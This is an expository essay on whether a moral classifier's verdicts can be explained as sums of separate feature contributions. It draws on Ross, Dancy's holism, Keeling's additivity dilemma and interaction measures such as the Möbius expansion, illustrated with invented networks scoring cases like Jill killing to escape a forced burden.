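# Contributory standards and holism in explaining a classifier's moral verdicts

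## What does it mean to say that a feature counts for or against an act?

A moral classifier is a computer program that takes a description of an act and returns a verdict of permissible or impermissible. Its builders usually collect cases that someone has already judged and adjust the program until its verdicts match those judgements, rather than writing moral rules into it. The program can become quite accurate even if its builders cannot say why it classified a given act as impermissible.

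The most natural way to explain a moral verdict is to list the features that count for and against the act. For example, the act was a killing, which counts against it, but it was also self-defence, which counts in its favour and was the stronger of the two. Moral philosophers have worked with such lists since at least 1930, but they disagree about how the features contribute. Some hold that each feature makes its own contribution, in the same direction every time. Others hold that a feature's contribution depends on what else is true of the case, and on one extreme view, certain combinations count only as wholes. Much the same disagreement arises for classifiers, except that anyone can inspect a classifier's internal workings and test it.

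In one case, Jill kills Jack, and his death frees her from a burden that someone forced on her. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), the philosopher Marcello Guarini discusses cases of this form, which he gave to a small neural network. The cases derive from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 essay on abortion, in which kidnappers knock you out and connect you to a famous violinist who needs your kidneys to filter his blood. If you disconnect yourself before nine months are up, he dies. Thomson argues that if you may walk away from the violinist, then abortion after rape is permissible too, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people object that walking away only lets the violinist die, while abortion is killing. Jill's case combines the forced burden with killing. Guarini takes no position on whether her act is permissible.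 Her release from the burden counts for the act, the killing counts against it, and there is no agreement on which outweighs the other.

### Two readings of "killing is wrong"

On one reading, "killing is wrong" is a total standard, meaning a rule without exceptions. Together with the fact that Jill killed Jack, it entails that Jill did wrong. This deduction is monotonic, which means that no extra premise can undo it. The conclusion still follows if we add that Jack was attacking her, or that she had no other way out.

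On the other reading, the same words express a contributory standard, or pro tanto standard (Latin for "to that extent"). Killing counts against an act, and other features may count for it. Guarini's illustration is self-defence: the killing contributes to impermissibility, the self-defence contributes to permissibility, and if the self-defence outweighs the killing, the act is permissible all things considered. For Jill and her burden, a contributory standard against killing and another in favour of escaping forced burdens give two opposed contributions and, so far, no verdict. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*: contributory principles specify contributions one at a time and leave us to work out the balance. (Some versions fix the size of each contribution as well as its direction,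 others only the direction.)

One could try to save the total reading by writing exceptions into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers "Killing is wrong except in self-defence." This permits killing an attacker, but it also wrongly permits killing as an overreaction to a minor attack, so the exception needs its own exception. The process may end somewhere, but critics of principles suspect that it doesn't.

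Dancy raises a different difficulty, which patching cannot remove. Suppose one total standard made every killing wrong and another made every escape from a forced burden right. Jill's act falls under both, but it cannot be both wrong and right overall, so one of the standards must be false. Total standards therefore cannot conflict, and a morality made only of them cannot allow for a case with real reasons on both sides. A theory with a single total standard, such as classical utilitarianism, avoids the contradiction, but Dancy objects that more than one kind of feature matters morally.

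The two readings differ largely in how they treat considerations that do not prevail. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, points out that an outweighed reason can stay in force and can, for example, create a duty to compensate or give grounds for regret. Suppose Jill's act is permissible. On the contributory reading, the killing still counted against it but was outweighed. On a total standard with an exception for forced burdens, the rule does not apply to her, and nothing in it implies that the killing counted at all. Both accounts give the same verdict, so we cannot tell from the verdict which is right.

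The contributory idea owes most to the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The person ought to break it, but Ross holds that the promise still matters. Breaking it "tends to be wrong" and relieving distress "tends to be right", and here the duty to relieve distress is more pressing. He called such tendencies prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it would be a duty proper were it not also an act of some other morally significant kind.

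Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty", because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may be an illusion, while he meant an objective fact about one element of the situation. He also conceded that a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty. His list, which he did not claim was complete, covers keeping promises, repairing past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. Killing Jack plainly violates the duty not to injure others, which Ross took to be more stringent than the duty to do good. Freedom from a forced burden has no obvious place on the list, though justice comes close.

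Ross held that we know with certainty that breaking a promise counts against an act, but that there is no principle for deriving what we ought to do on the whole from our several prima facie duties. He compared reaching this overall verdict to judging a poem, since nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from its particular beauties and defects.

### Features that change direction

Ross assumed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Dancy calls this assumption atomism, the view that if a feature is a reason in one case, it is a reason in the same direction wherever it occurs. He rejects it for holism, which he defines in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) as the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

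Dancy's clearest example is about belief. If a ball looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the ball's looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy insists that the red look then no longer supports "red" at all, so this is not a case of a stronger reason for "blue" outweighing a reason for "red".

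An atomist might grant all this for belief but deny it for morality. Dancy finds that strange, since moral reasoning would then work differently from every other kind. The atomist's better reply is to build the condition into the reason. Perhaps the full reason is "it looks red to someone who hasn't taken the drug", which always counts in the same direction. Dancy answers a similar move with the example of promises. He treats the fact that nobody extorted a promise from you as a condition that allows the promise to be a reason, not as a further reason to keep it. He seems right that the two facts play different roles. But either description would give the same predictions about which promises people ought to keep, and this will matter for a network, where outputs are the first thing anyone can observe.

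Holism is also a claim about what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that holism allows some features to be reasons of the same direction and force in every actual case. So even many cases in which killing counts against the act do not refute holism. Holism is easier to test in a classifier with a fixed list of inputs, because the classifier's only possible cases are those that the inputs can describe.

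Atomism implies that if killing counts against an act in any case, it counts against Jill's. A holist may agree that it counts against her act, or may hold that the killing lacks its usual force because of the forced burden. Neither position determines whether she acted permissibly.

### Holism without particularism

Dancy is a particularist as well as a holist, and people often confuse the two views. Holism is a view about how reasons work from case to case. Particularism, in the form Dancy now defends, is the claim that moral thought and judgement do not depend on a suitable supply of principles, whereas generalists hold that they do.

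Holism is the main argument for particularism, but one simple objection is that a feature's behaviour may vary according to a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the two views illustrates this with one reading of Kant. On that reading, the fact that an act would advance someone's happiness counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and counts for nothing otherwise. Happiness then varies as holism allows, yet Kant's theory is clearly not particularist. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that hold are "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would count only when it was free of malice, and the principle linking the two would not be an accident.

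Ross was an atomist about contributions but still denied that any principle yields the overall verdict, so whether a feature always contributes in the same way is a separate question from whether rules determine the verdict. If killing pushed a classifier's output by different amounts, or even in different directions, in different cases, that would not show that the classifier works without rules, because a short rule might state exactly when the push changes.

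The same entry reports a further problem, raised by Selim Berker (2007), about what "counting in favour" means. Berker uses the term "combinatorial function" for a function that takes all the reasons in a situation, and whether each counts for or against an act, and returns which acts are right or wrong. Particularists deny that anyone could write this function down in finite form. Berker argues that this leaves them without a coherent idea of a reason, because the phrase "counting in favour" gets its meaning from how features combine into a verdict. Whether or not this argument succeeds against Dancy, a trained network does contain a finite function from inputs to a verdict. It remains open whether that function works through separate contributions.

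Dancy helped to bring neural networks into the dispute. Critics had asked how anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong if there were no principles to learn. According to Guarini, Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how. These networks follow rules of a sort, the equations that train and run them, but nobody gives them the rule that killing is wrong.

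### From a case to a verdict

The simplest classifier starts with a fixed list of features, say killing, letting die, revenge, self-defence and freedom from a forced burden. It represents each case as a row of numbers, with 1 for each feature that is present and 0 for each that is absent, so Jill's case is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The program multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a graded score. With invented weights of −3 for killing and +2 for freedom from a forced burden, Jill's case scores −3 + 2 = −1. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. The program classifies an act as permissible if it scores zero or above and impermissible if it scores below zero, so it classifies Jill's act as impermissible.

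A neural network puts at least one layer of intermediate units between the features and the score. Each unit combines several inputs, and the score depends on the units, so there may be no single number in the network that is the weight of killing. This makes it hard to tell by inspection whether each feature contributes separately. Many recent classifiers also take in ordinary sentences instead of a prepared list of features, so an investigator has to identify the features as well.

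Applying the threshold discards information about the score. If another feature added half a point in Jill's favour, her score would rise from −1 to −0.5 but the verdict would not change, even though the feature counted for the act. Contributions are therefore best understood as contributions to the score. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain a similar division in moral theory to engineers. One reason can favour an act more strongly than another does, but right and wrong do not come in degrees.

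The parallel is not exact. Guarini's network had a training target of 1 for every permissible case and −1 for every impermissible one, however mild or grave. Targets like these do not make a lower score mean a worse act. A score far from the threshold may reflect only how clearly a case resembles others with the same label.

Explaining Jill's verdict by contributions means stating how far each feature moved the score and in which direction, and showing that these amounts together produce the score the network computed. In the invented example, this explanation is true. Killing lowered the score by three points, and freedom raised it by two, which was not enough to offset the killing. A second network might give −3 to killing alone, +2 to freedom alone, and −4 to the two together. It would return the same verdict on Jill, but it would be false to say that her freedom counted two points in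 her favour, since adding freedom to the killing lowered the score from −3 to −4.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of this kind describes only the network, not the morality of the act. Väyrynen distinguishes reasons that justify from reasons that explain. The driver's being drunk is a reason why the car crashed, but it doesn't justify the crash. A feature's effect on a score is likewise an explanatory reason. If someone trained a classifier on labels from people who admire revenge, an accurate explanation of it would list revenge as counting in favour of an act, but that wouldn't make revenge morally better. Similarly, Knoks and Slavkovik point out that when a system's designers simply stipulate that certain norms are the moral ones, calling its behaviour "moral" means only that it complies with those norms.

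A classifier can match human labels well without reliably tracking what the labels are about. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on the Moral Stories dataset against contrast sets, which are altered versions of the original cases. The classifiers performed substantially worse on the altered cases.

The same caution applies to Dancy's suggestion about networks. A network in which killing counted against some acts and in favour of others would show that a system can learn to sort cases that way. That would answer critics who doubted that anyone could learn morality without principles, but it would leave open whether the same feature can actually be a moral reason for one act and against another.

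## When is a verdict a sum of separate contributions?

In the simplest invented classifier for Jill's case, killing had a weight of −3, freedom from a forced burden had a weight of +2, and the score was their sum. Philosophers who talk about weighing reasons often have a sum like this in mind. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2021), Geoff Keeling defines such a sum precisely enough to prove which verdicts it can and cannot produce.

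### One weight for each feature

Keeling divides a situation into factors. Each factor x has the value 1 if it obtains and −1 if it doesn't. When you are deciding whether to go to the dentist, the factors might be that you have toothache and that you will have to pay, so toothache with a free appointment is the situation (1, −1). With n factors there are 2ⁿ situations, and Keeling assumes that every one of them is possible. Each factor also has a weight w, whose sign gives the direction of the reason and whose size gives its strength. The total is

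w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Keeling says that you ought to act if this total is high enough, but uses "ought" to mean "may". The total must be greater than zero on a strict threshold, and at least zero on a weak one.

The additive model's weights stay the same from one situation to the next, so whether something is a reason, and how strong a reason it is, never depends on which other reasons are present. The model is therefore atomist, and its contributory standards are strong ones, since they fix both the direction and the amount of each contribution. It also supplies a rule for getting from the contributions to the verdict, which Ross thought nobody could supply.

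A single artificial neuron, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s, uses the same formula, except that training can usually set the neuron's threshold to any number. Engineers often get the same effect by keeping the threshold at zero and adding a constant, called a bias, to the sum.

### Verdicts that no weights can produce

In one of Keeling's examples, a switch in London and a switch in Chicago control a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It goes off only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are currently up. Two villains, neither aware of the other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. If both do, the switches match again and the bomb doesn't go off.

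With a weak threshold, the two weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- both villains get in: w₁ + w₂ < 0
- only the first gets in: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0
- only the second gets in: −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- neither gets in: −w₁ − w₂ < 0

Adding the first and last conditions gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. Replacing zero with a free threshold t doesn't help. The first and last conditions then add up to 0 < 2t, so t must be positive, but the middle two add up to 0 ≥ 2t, so t must be zero or negative.

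The four situations are the corners of a square, and each choice of weights and threshold corresponds to a straight line, with one verdict on one side and the opposite verdict on the other. "Exactly one" requires one verdict at two diagonally opposite corners and the opposite verdict at the other two, and no straight line can separate those pairs. A set of verdicts is linearly separable if a straight line can separate the two verdicts or, with more features, if a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart can.

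Of the 16 ways to assign verdicts to the four situations, all but two are linearly separable. The exceptions are "exactly one" (exclusive-or) and its reverse, "both or neither". With three features, 104 of the 256 possible patterns are separable. With five, as in Jill's row of inputs, only about one in 45,000 is. But most of those patterns are a jumble that nobody would take for a morality, so this small fraction is weaker evidence against the additive model than it seems.

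An additivist can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that a villain getting past the guards matters only because of that. Keeling accepts that this reply isn't obviously ad hoc. A network with a layer of intermediate units can do something similar. Suppose one unit gives 1 when at least one villain gets in, and another gives 1 when both do. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives 1 when exactly one villain gets in and 0 otherwise. The output is then a weighted sum of the intermediate units, but not of the inputs that record whether each villain got in.

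### Keeling's dilemma

Exclusive-or cases are rather contrived, so Keeling rests his argument on more ordinary ones. Suppose you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people if you could afford it, and you pass someone in need. The promise and kindness are each reason enough to give, so you ought to give if at least one of them applies. In a second case, you are a witness, and the court asks you to affirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state. You ought to affirm it only if doing so is both honest, meaning that you did see it, and just, which it might not be if the state is illegitimate.

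When one factor obtains and the other doesn't, the total is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁, which are the same number with opposite signs. In an "at least one" case, both totals must pass the threshold, which happens only if the weights are equal and a total of zero passes. In a "both" case, both totals must fail, which happens only if the weights are equal and a total of zero fails. The weak threshold therefore handles only "at least one" cases and the strict threshold only "both" cases. Keeling concludes that we should reject the additive model, because both kinds of case exist.

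Denying that either kind of case exists creates a problem. If there are no "at least one" cases, two sufficient reasons can never occur together. Presumably one would have to disable the other, and then they would not be separate. If there are no "both" cases, we hardly need addition and could replace it with the simpler rule that you may act whenever you have a sufficient reason.

Keeling considers four ways to repair the model. One is to let the threshold vary, strict for some cases and weak for others. But something has to determine which threshold applies, and it can't be that the case is a "both" case, since that is a fact about the verdicts the threshold is supposed to explain. A ranking of reasons can't break the ties, because the same two reasons can appear in cases with a strict threshold and in cases with a weak one. A witness asked whether defendants 1 and 2 entered the bank must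 have seen both, but one asked whether either entered need only have seen one. Leaving the choice to judgement doesn't help much either. If the judgement follows a principle, we need to know the principle, and if it doesn't, the verdict is arbitrary.

Another repair replaces exact weights with ranges, say from 0.5 to 1. We could then permit an act if some choice of weights within the ranges favours it, or only if every choice does. The first rule handles "at least one" cases but not "both" cases, and the second does the reverse, so we face the same dilemma.

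The third repair gives an absent factor the value 0 instead of −1, so an absent reason adds nothing to the total. If the promise and the kindness each have a weight of 10, the total is 10 or 20 when at least one is present, and the strict threshold gives the right verdicts. The strict threshold still fails in the witness case, because honesty alone and justice alone must each total zero or less, so the two together can't total more than zero. The weak threshold fails in both kinds of case, because it permits the act even when there are no reasons.

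The last repair is to add a bias. With values of 1 and −1, "both" cases need a negative bias and "at least one" cases need a positive one, so no single bias works for the two kinds of case. Keeling also objects that a bias works like an extra reason that doesn't correspond to anything we notice when we deliberate.

For a classifier, though, combining the last two repairs removes most of the difficulty. For example, absent features can have the value 0, the bias can be −3, and the weights can be 4 each for the promise and the kindness and 2 each for honesty and justice. Kindness alone then scores 1, honesty alone scores −1, and honesty and justice together score 1. Keeling mentions in a note that biases solve the problem when absent factors count as 0, but he thinks the drawbacks are too great. That is a fair objection to a theory of reasons, which should explain what the bias is. It matters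 little for a description of a network, where the bias is just another number set in training.

A sum can give the right verdicts even in the two bank cases if the wording of the question is an input. If each sighting weighs 2, the bias stays at −3, and a question about either defendant adds 2, one sighting scores −1 for the "and" question and 1 for the "or" question. This doesn't contradict Keeling's theorem, which he restricts to cases whose background factors balance, because here they don't. Exclusive-or is the more serious limit, because no bias can produce it from the original two features.

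### Measuring the interaction of two features

A network whose verdicts are linearly separable may not be adding separate contributions, so we have to look at its scores to find out whether it is. Suppose the second invented network in Jill's case, which gave −3 to killing, +2 to freedom and −4 to the two together, gives 0 when neither is present. An additive model with weights of −3 and +2 would reach the same four verdicts, but it would score Jill's case at −1, not −4.

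If f is the score, the interaction of two features is

f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

For the second network, the interaction is −4 + 3 − 2 + 0 = −3. Adding freedom to an otherwise empty case raises the score by 2, and adding it to a killing lowers the score by 1. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, or −1 − 2. Comparing the effects of adding killing instead gives the same answer, because the formula treats the two features alike. If the interaction is zero, each feature has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

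The last term corrects for the bias. If a network starts every case at 5, each single-feature score includes that 5, so subtracting both scores removes it twice. Adding f(neither), which also includes the 5, puts it back once.

### More than two features

With three or more features, pairs are not enough, because the interaction of two features may itself depend on a third. The Möbius expansion deals with this by giving every set of features its own term. The term for a set is whatever remains of its score after we subtract the terms of all the smaller sets inside it, starting with the empty set. In symbols,

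m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself, and |S| is the number of features in S. Adding up the terms of all the subsets of S gives back f(S). *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works through the case of two features, where the term for the pair is exactly the interaction defined above.

Consider a classifier that condemns killing, excuses it in self-defence, and withdraws the excuse if the threat was minor. With invented scores, its expansion looks like this:

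| Features present | Score | Term for this set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| killing | −3 | −3 |
| self-defence | 0 | 0 |
| minor threat | 0 | 0 |
| killing, self-defence | 1 | 4 |
| killing, minor threat | −3 | 0 |
| self-defence, minor threat | 0 | 0 |
| all three | −3 | −4 |

The exception for self-defence is a term for a pair of features, and the exception to that exception is a term for all three. The other terms are zero, so a killing in self-defence against a minor threat scores −3 + 4 − 4 = −3.

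We can also use the table to calculate each feature's marginal effect. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that adding a feature to a case changes the score by the sum of the terms that contain that feature and otherwise only features already in the case. Self-defence adds 0 to an empty case, 4 to a killing, and 4 − 4 = 0 to a killing that met a minor threat. The score is additive exactly when every term for two or more features is zero, because each feature then adds only its own term, whatever else is present.

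Computing the whole expansion generally takes 2ⁿ runs of the model for n features, so Jill's five features need 32 runs. *Learning to Understand* (2024) applies the expansion to a language model trained to judge whether film reviews are favourable, and gives a score to every subset of the words in a sentence. A sentence of 20 words needs more than a million runs.

The terms also depend on the baseline, the case we start from. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the expansion to explain the difference between two chosen inputs, a baseline and a changed version, by building mixtures that take some features from each. In the second network, freedom's own term is +2 if the baseline is an empty case and −1 if the baseline is a killing. But whether the network is additive doesn't depend on the baseline, because if the interactions are all zero from one baseline, they are zero from every other.

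### How the scale changes the answer

A third network gives −3 to killing, +1 to freedom, −2 to both together and 0 to neither. Its interaction is −2 + 3 − 1 + 0 = 0, so its scores are additive.

Many networks pass the score through a squashing function before they output it, commonly the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It turns the four scores into about −0.995, 0.762, −0.964 and 0. The interaction is now −0.964 + 0.995 − 0.762 + 0, or about −0.73, although we have changed only the point at which we read the network's output. Adding freedom still raises the output, but by 0.762 in an empty case and by only about 0.03 in a case with killing, because tanh is almost flat at −3. If we keep only the verdicts, both cases with killing are impermissible and both cases without it are permissible, so freedom appears not to matter at all.

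Changing the scale can also remove an interaction. Suppose a network gives an empty case a score of 1, killing 0.2, freedom 1.5 and the two together 0.3. The interaction is −0.4. But killing divides the score by five with or without freedom, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the interaction is zero on a log scale.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. In the second network, freedom raised the score from 0 to 2 in one case and lowered it from −3 to −4 in the other. No such rescaling can turn a fall into a rise, so none can give freedom the same effect in both cases. A feature whose effect changes direction is therefore much stronger evidence against additivity than one whose effect changes only in size.

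If a network ends in tanh, it makes sense to look for addition before the tanh, because that is where the last layer adds up its inputs. But those inputs usually come from intermediate units, which may apply squashing functions of their own, so features can interact before they reach the final sum.

### Equal scores from different workings

Suppose we replace the third network with a table of four entries: 0 for neither feature, −3 for killing alone, +1 for freedom alone and −2 for "killing with freedom". When both features are present, the table returns the −2 stored for the pair without adding the entries for killing and freedom, so the pair contributes as a unit and neither feature has a separate share.

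The table and the adding network give the same score in all four cases, on any scale, and the interaction is zero for both. The four scores therefore can't rule out an indivisible contribution. We can describe the result as −3 plus 1, but the scores don't show that the system computed it that way.

A nonzero interaction doesn't prove that a contribution is indivisible either. The second network's score of −4 for Jill might be a contribution from the pair as a whole. It might equally be −3 from killing and −1 from freedom, if freedom has changed direction, or −6 from killing and +2 from freedom, if freedom has doubled the force of the killing. The four scores fit all three descriptions.

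In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker uses this latitude to defend addition, arguing that under holism an apparent failure of addition may just be a case in which the context has changed the weights. Dalia Drai had already objected that such a view has no principled way to assign default weights, the weights that reasons have before context alters them. Tucker replies that we can work backwards to them. Even so, if we can choose new weights for each case after seeing its score, some choice will always fit. For "−6 and +2" to explain anything about a network, we would need independent evidence that killing counted double.

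### Additive relative to which features?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* reports that everyone now rejects the view that reasons always combine by addition. In one counterexample, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. The usual reply is that heat and rain matter only through how miserable the run would be, which in effect replaces two features with one. Another counterexample is that shooting someone would cause pain and would also cause severe pain. We shouldn't add these together, because the second already includes the first. Tucker's more careful principle, Restricted Addition, allows for both counterexamples. On this principle, fundamental reasons for fully specified options add up, provided that they don't overlap and that we hold fixed whatever enables,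 disables or modifies them.

Campbell Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) takes the point about overlap much further. It assigns value to propositions and counts one proposition as part of another if the second entails the first. The value of "X and Y" can't simply be the value of X plus the value of Y, because that counts any overlap twice. For example, "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so simple addition would make X worth twice itself, which is possible only if every proposition is worth nothing. "Killing" and "freedom" overlap too, because both entail "killing or freedom". Brown's corrected definition adds to the value of X only the value of the largest part of "X and Y" that doesn't overlap with X, which is "not X, or Y".

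Additivity in this sense does not restrict the values of whole cases. Brown takes the smallest parts of a case to be propositions that each rule out exactly one complete case. With n complete cases there are n smallest parts, so we can write the values of the cases as n equations in n unknowns and solve for the values of the parts, which Brown calls reverse engineering.

The method works even for the second network, where killing and freedom had an interaction of −3. The part that rules out "neither" gets −5/3, the one that rules out killing alone gets 4/3, the one that rules out freedom alone gets −11/3, and the one that rules out both together gets 7/3. Jill's case entails the first three, and −5/3 + 4/3 − 11/3 = −4, which is the score the network gave it. The sum is correct, but it fails as an explanation. Nobody would say that Jill's act gained 4/3 because it was not a killing without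 freedom from a burden. Brown anticipates the complaint that this is cheating. He replies that he is discussing only whether the values add up, and that he finds it implausible that the values of these tiny parts explain the values of wholes.

The interaction formula is more demanding, because it uses only the scores of complete cases. In an additive network, any three of the four scores determine the fourth. Brown allows that additivity is a substantial claim when the parts can exist on their own. We can cut a painting in half, and if its merit is the contrast between its halves, the whole may be worth more than the two halves separately. A classifier's input features can also be separated. A real killing may always have some other morally relevant feature, but we can give a network an input with killing set to 1 and everything else set to 0.

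Whether a verdict is a sum of separate contributions still depends on which features we list. Brown's example is a view attributed to Kant, on which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Suppose the values are 6 for virtuous and happy, 4 for virtuous and unhappy, 2 for vicious and unhappy, and 0 for vicious and happy. If the features are virtue and happiness, the interaction is 6 − 4 − 0 + 2 = 4. Graham Oddie, whose proposal Brown discusses, replaces happiness with desert, which is present when a virtuous person is happy or a vicious person is unhappy. The interaction of virtue and desert is 6 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the same values are additive, with virtue worth 4 and desert worth 2.

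If combinations may count as features, additivity becomes trivial, because every classifier is additive on a list that includes all of them. If we add "killing to escape a burden" to the second network's list with a weight of −3, Jill's score is −3 for the killing, +2 for the freedom and −3 for the new feature, for a total of −4. *Faith-Shap* (2022) gives the general result that any function of a set of features is a weighted sum with one term for each subset, and the weights are the Möbius terms.

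Keeling's assumption that factors can occur in any mixture would rule out this new feature, which can't be present without the other two. But virtue and desert can occur in any mixture, so the assumption doesn't exclude Oddie's substitution. Under the assumption, some values still can't be made additive. For example, if being both virtuous and happy is worth 1 and the other three cases are worth 0, no pair of independent features makes the values additive. Brown regards Oddie's insistence on independent features as arbitrary, partly because it makes additivity impossible whenever the number of complete cases is prime.

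When a classifier has a fixed list of inputs, its builder has already chosen the features, and on any given scale the score either is or isn't additive in those inputs. Verdicts also differ in how many features a single term must combine. A rule that requires exactly one of two features to be present needs a term for the pair. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that deciding whether an odd number of features is present requires a term that combines all of them, however many there are.

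## In how many ways can one feature's contribution depend on the others?

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0 to an empty case, −3 to killing, +2 to self-defence and +0.5 to killing in self-defence. Adding the two separate scores would give −3 + 2 = −1 and make the act impermissible, but the classifier permits it. The interaction is 0.5 + 3 − 2 + 0 = 1.5, but we can't tell from that alone whether killing still counts against the act.

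We can compare killing's marginal effect in the two contexts. Added to an empty case, killing lowers the score by 3. Added to self-defence, it lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, a fall of 1.5. Killing therefore counts half as much against an act of self-defence, but it still counts against it. If we keep the first three scores and change only the last, we get other results:

| Score for killing in self-defence | Interaction | Effect of adding killing to self-defence | How killing counts there |
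|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −3 | against, in full |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | against, but less |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | not at all |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | in favour |

The effect of killing in self-defence is −3 plus the interaction, so killing keeps its direction as long as the interaction is below 3. The effect of adding self-defence to a killing is 2 plus the interaction, so self-defence keeps its direction as long as the interaction is above −2. So two features can interact quite strongly without either changing direction.

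Guarini orders the philosophical views on this question by how "nonlocal" they make reasons. A reason is more nonlocal the more we need to know about the rest of a case to say what one feature contributes.

### Fixed amounts and fixed directions

A strong contributory standard requires killing's marginal effect to be the same in every context. In a classifier with five input features, killing can be added to 16 combinations of the other four, and the classifier fails the standard if the effect differs in even one of them. The classifier above fails because killing's effect is −3 in one context and −1.5 in another.

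That doesn't refute every form of atomism. *Atomism About Value* (2004) calls a feature morally fundamental in a context if no other fact about value determines what it contributes there. The paper defends three theses: all moral value ultimately comes from fundamental features, a fundamental feature always contributes the same, and fundamental features are simple. This view allows that a promise may count for a lot in one case and for nothing in another. Perhaps promises matter only because breaking them lets people down, and letting people down always counts the same.

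The atomist can say this about any feature whose contribution varies, which makes the view hard to refute with examples. A holist would do better to attack the second thesis. The fact that someone extorted a promise isn't obviously a fact about value, yet it seems to change what the promise contributes. A classifier's inputs may not be fundamental in this sense. If killing's effect varies, the classifier has no strong standard for killing, but something the network computes from its inputs might still make a constant contribution.

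Other atomists build the conditions into the reason, as with the drug and the red-looking ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism reports a worry that such large reasons would seldom recur. Five input features allow only 32 complete cases, and a reason as large as a complete case occurs in just one of them, so its contribution has no chance to vary.

A weak contributory standard fixes only the direction of a feature's contribution. It is attractive because many people believe that killing always counts against an act, but more against some acts than others. The test is whether killing's marginal effect has the same sign in every context, and the classifier above passes. Applying a squashing function such as tanh doesn't change this result, though it can change the result of the test for a strong standard.

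Weak standards also allow verdicts that no weighted sum can produce. Suppose a classifier permits an operation if the patient consents and the risk is low, or if it is an emergency and there is no alternative. Each of the four features only counts in favour. In a weighted sum, the totals for consent and low risk, and for emergency and no alternative, would both have to reach the threshold. The totals for consent and emergency, and for low risk and no alternative, would both have to fall below it. This is impossible because the first two totals contain the same four weights as the last two, so the two pairs must have the same sum.

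Even weak standards can't accommodate the case of the two villains and the bomb. The fact that the second villain got past the guards is a reason to panic if the first villain failed, but a reason not to panic if the first succeeded.

### Enablers, disablers, amplifiers and attenuators

Holists have names for the ways context can change a feature's contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates them with a funny remark. A remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark is also offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, so offensiveness is a disabler. If the mood is too sombre, the humour counts for more, so the mood is an amplifier. An attenuator would make the humour count for less.

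*A Holist Balance Scale* defines these exactly. Tucker starts with a feature's default weight. An enabler explains why a feature with no default weight has weight in some context, and a disabler explains why a feature with default weight has none. A feature's weight after accounting for enablers and disablers is its conditioned weight. Amplifiers explain why its final weight, which he calls its embedded weight, is greater than its conditioned weight, and attenuators explain why it is less.

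Each of the four roles changes a feature's marginal effect differently, but none reverses its direction. A disabler reduces the effect to zero, and an enabler moves it away from zero. An attenuator brings it closer to zero, and an amplifier moves it further away.

The same fact can play different roles in different cases. Guarini's example is planning. If bank robbers plan in detail how to kill the tellers, the planning makes the killing worse. But if a country under attack plans how to kill invading soldiers within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad, because it keeps the violence under control.

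Brad Hooker suggests that the distinction between reasons, enablers, disablers and the rest is unnecessary, and argues that it wouldn't entail particularism even if it were sound. He has a point about predicting a classifier's scores, since we can list the score for every combination of features without calling anything a disabler. But the labels help us explain briefly why one feature's effect changes from case to case.

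Guarini calls a list of conditions surveyable if someone can use it as a premise in practical reasoning. His weak standards may have enablers and disablers, provided that the list of them is surveyable, but the list of amplifiers and attenuators can be any length. If we can't survey the amplifiers and attenuators, we still know that killing counts against an act and are unsure only how much. But if we can't survey the disablers, we can say only that killing sometimes counts against an act, which is not much help to anyone deciding what to do. There might still be a true principle stating exactly when killing counts, but Guarini denies that it would be a standard.

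He doesn't say how long a list is too long, and any figure would depend on the vocabulary available. With 20 other features, there are more than a million contexts in which killing might or might not count. Listing them one at a time is impractical, but "unless the victim was about to kill someone" could cover half of them in one line. The limit would also depend on who is reasoning, since a computer could easily use a list that no human could. Surveyability is therefore partly a fact about us and not only about the network. This is reasonable in a theory of explanation, because an explanation has to be short enough for someone to follow, though it would be a defect in a theory of how the network works.

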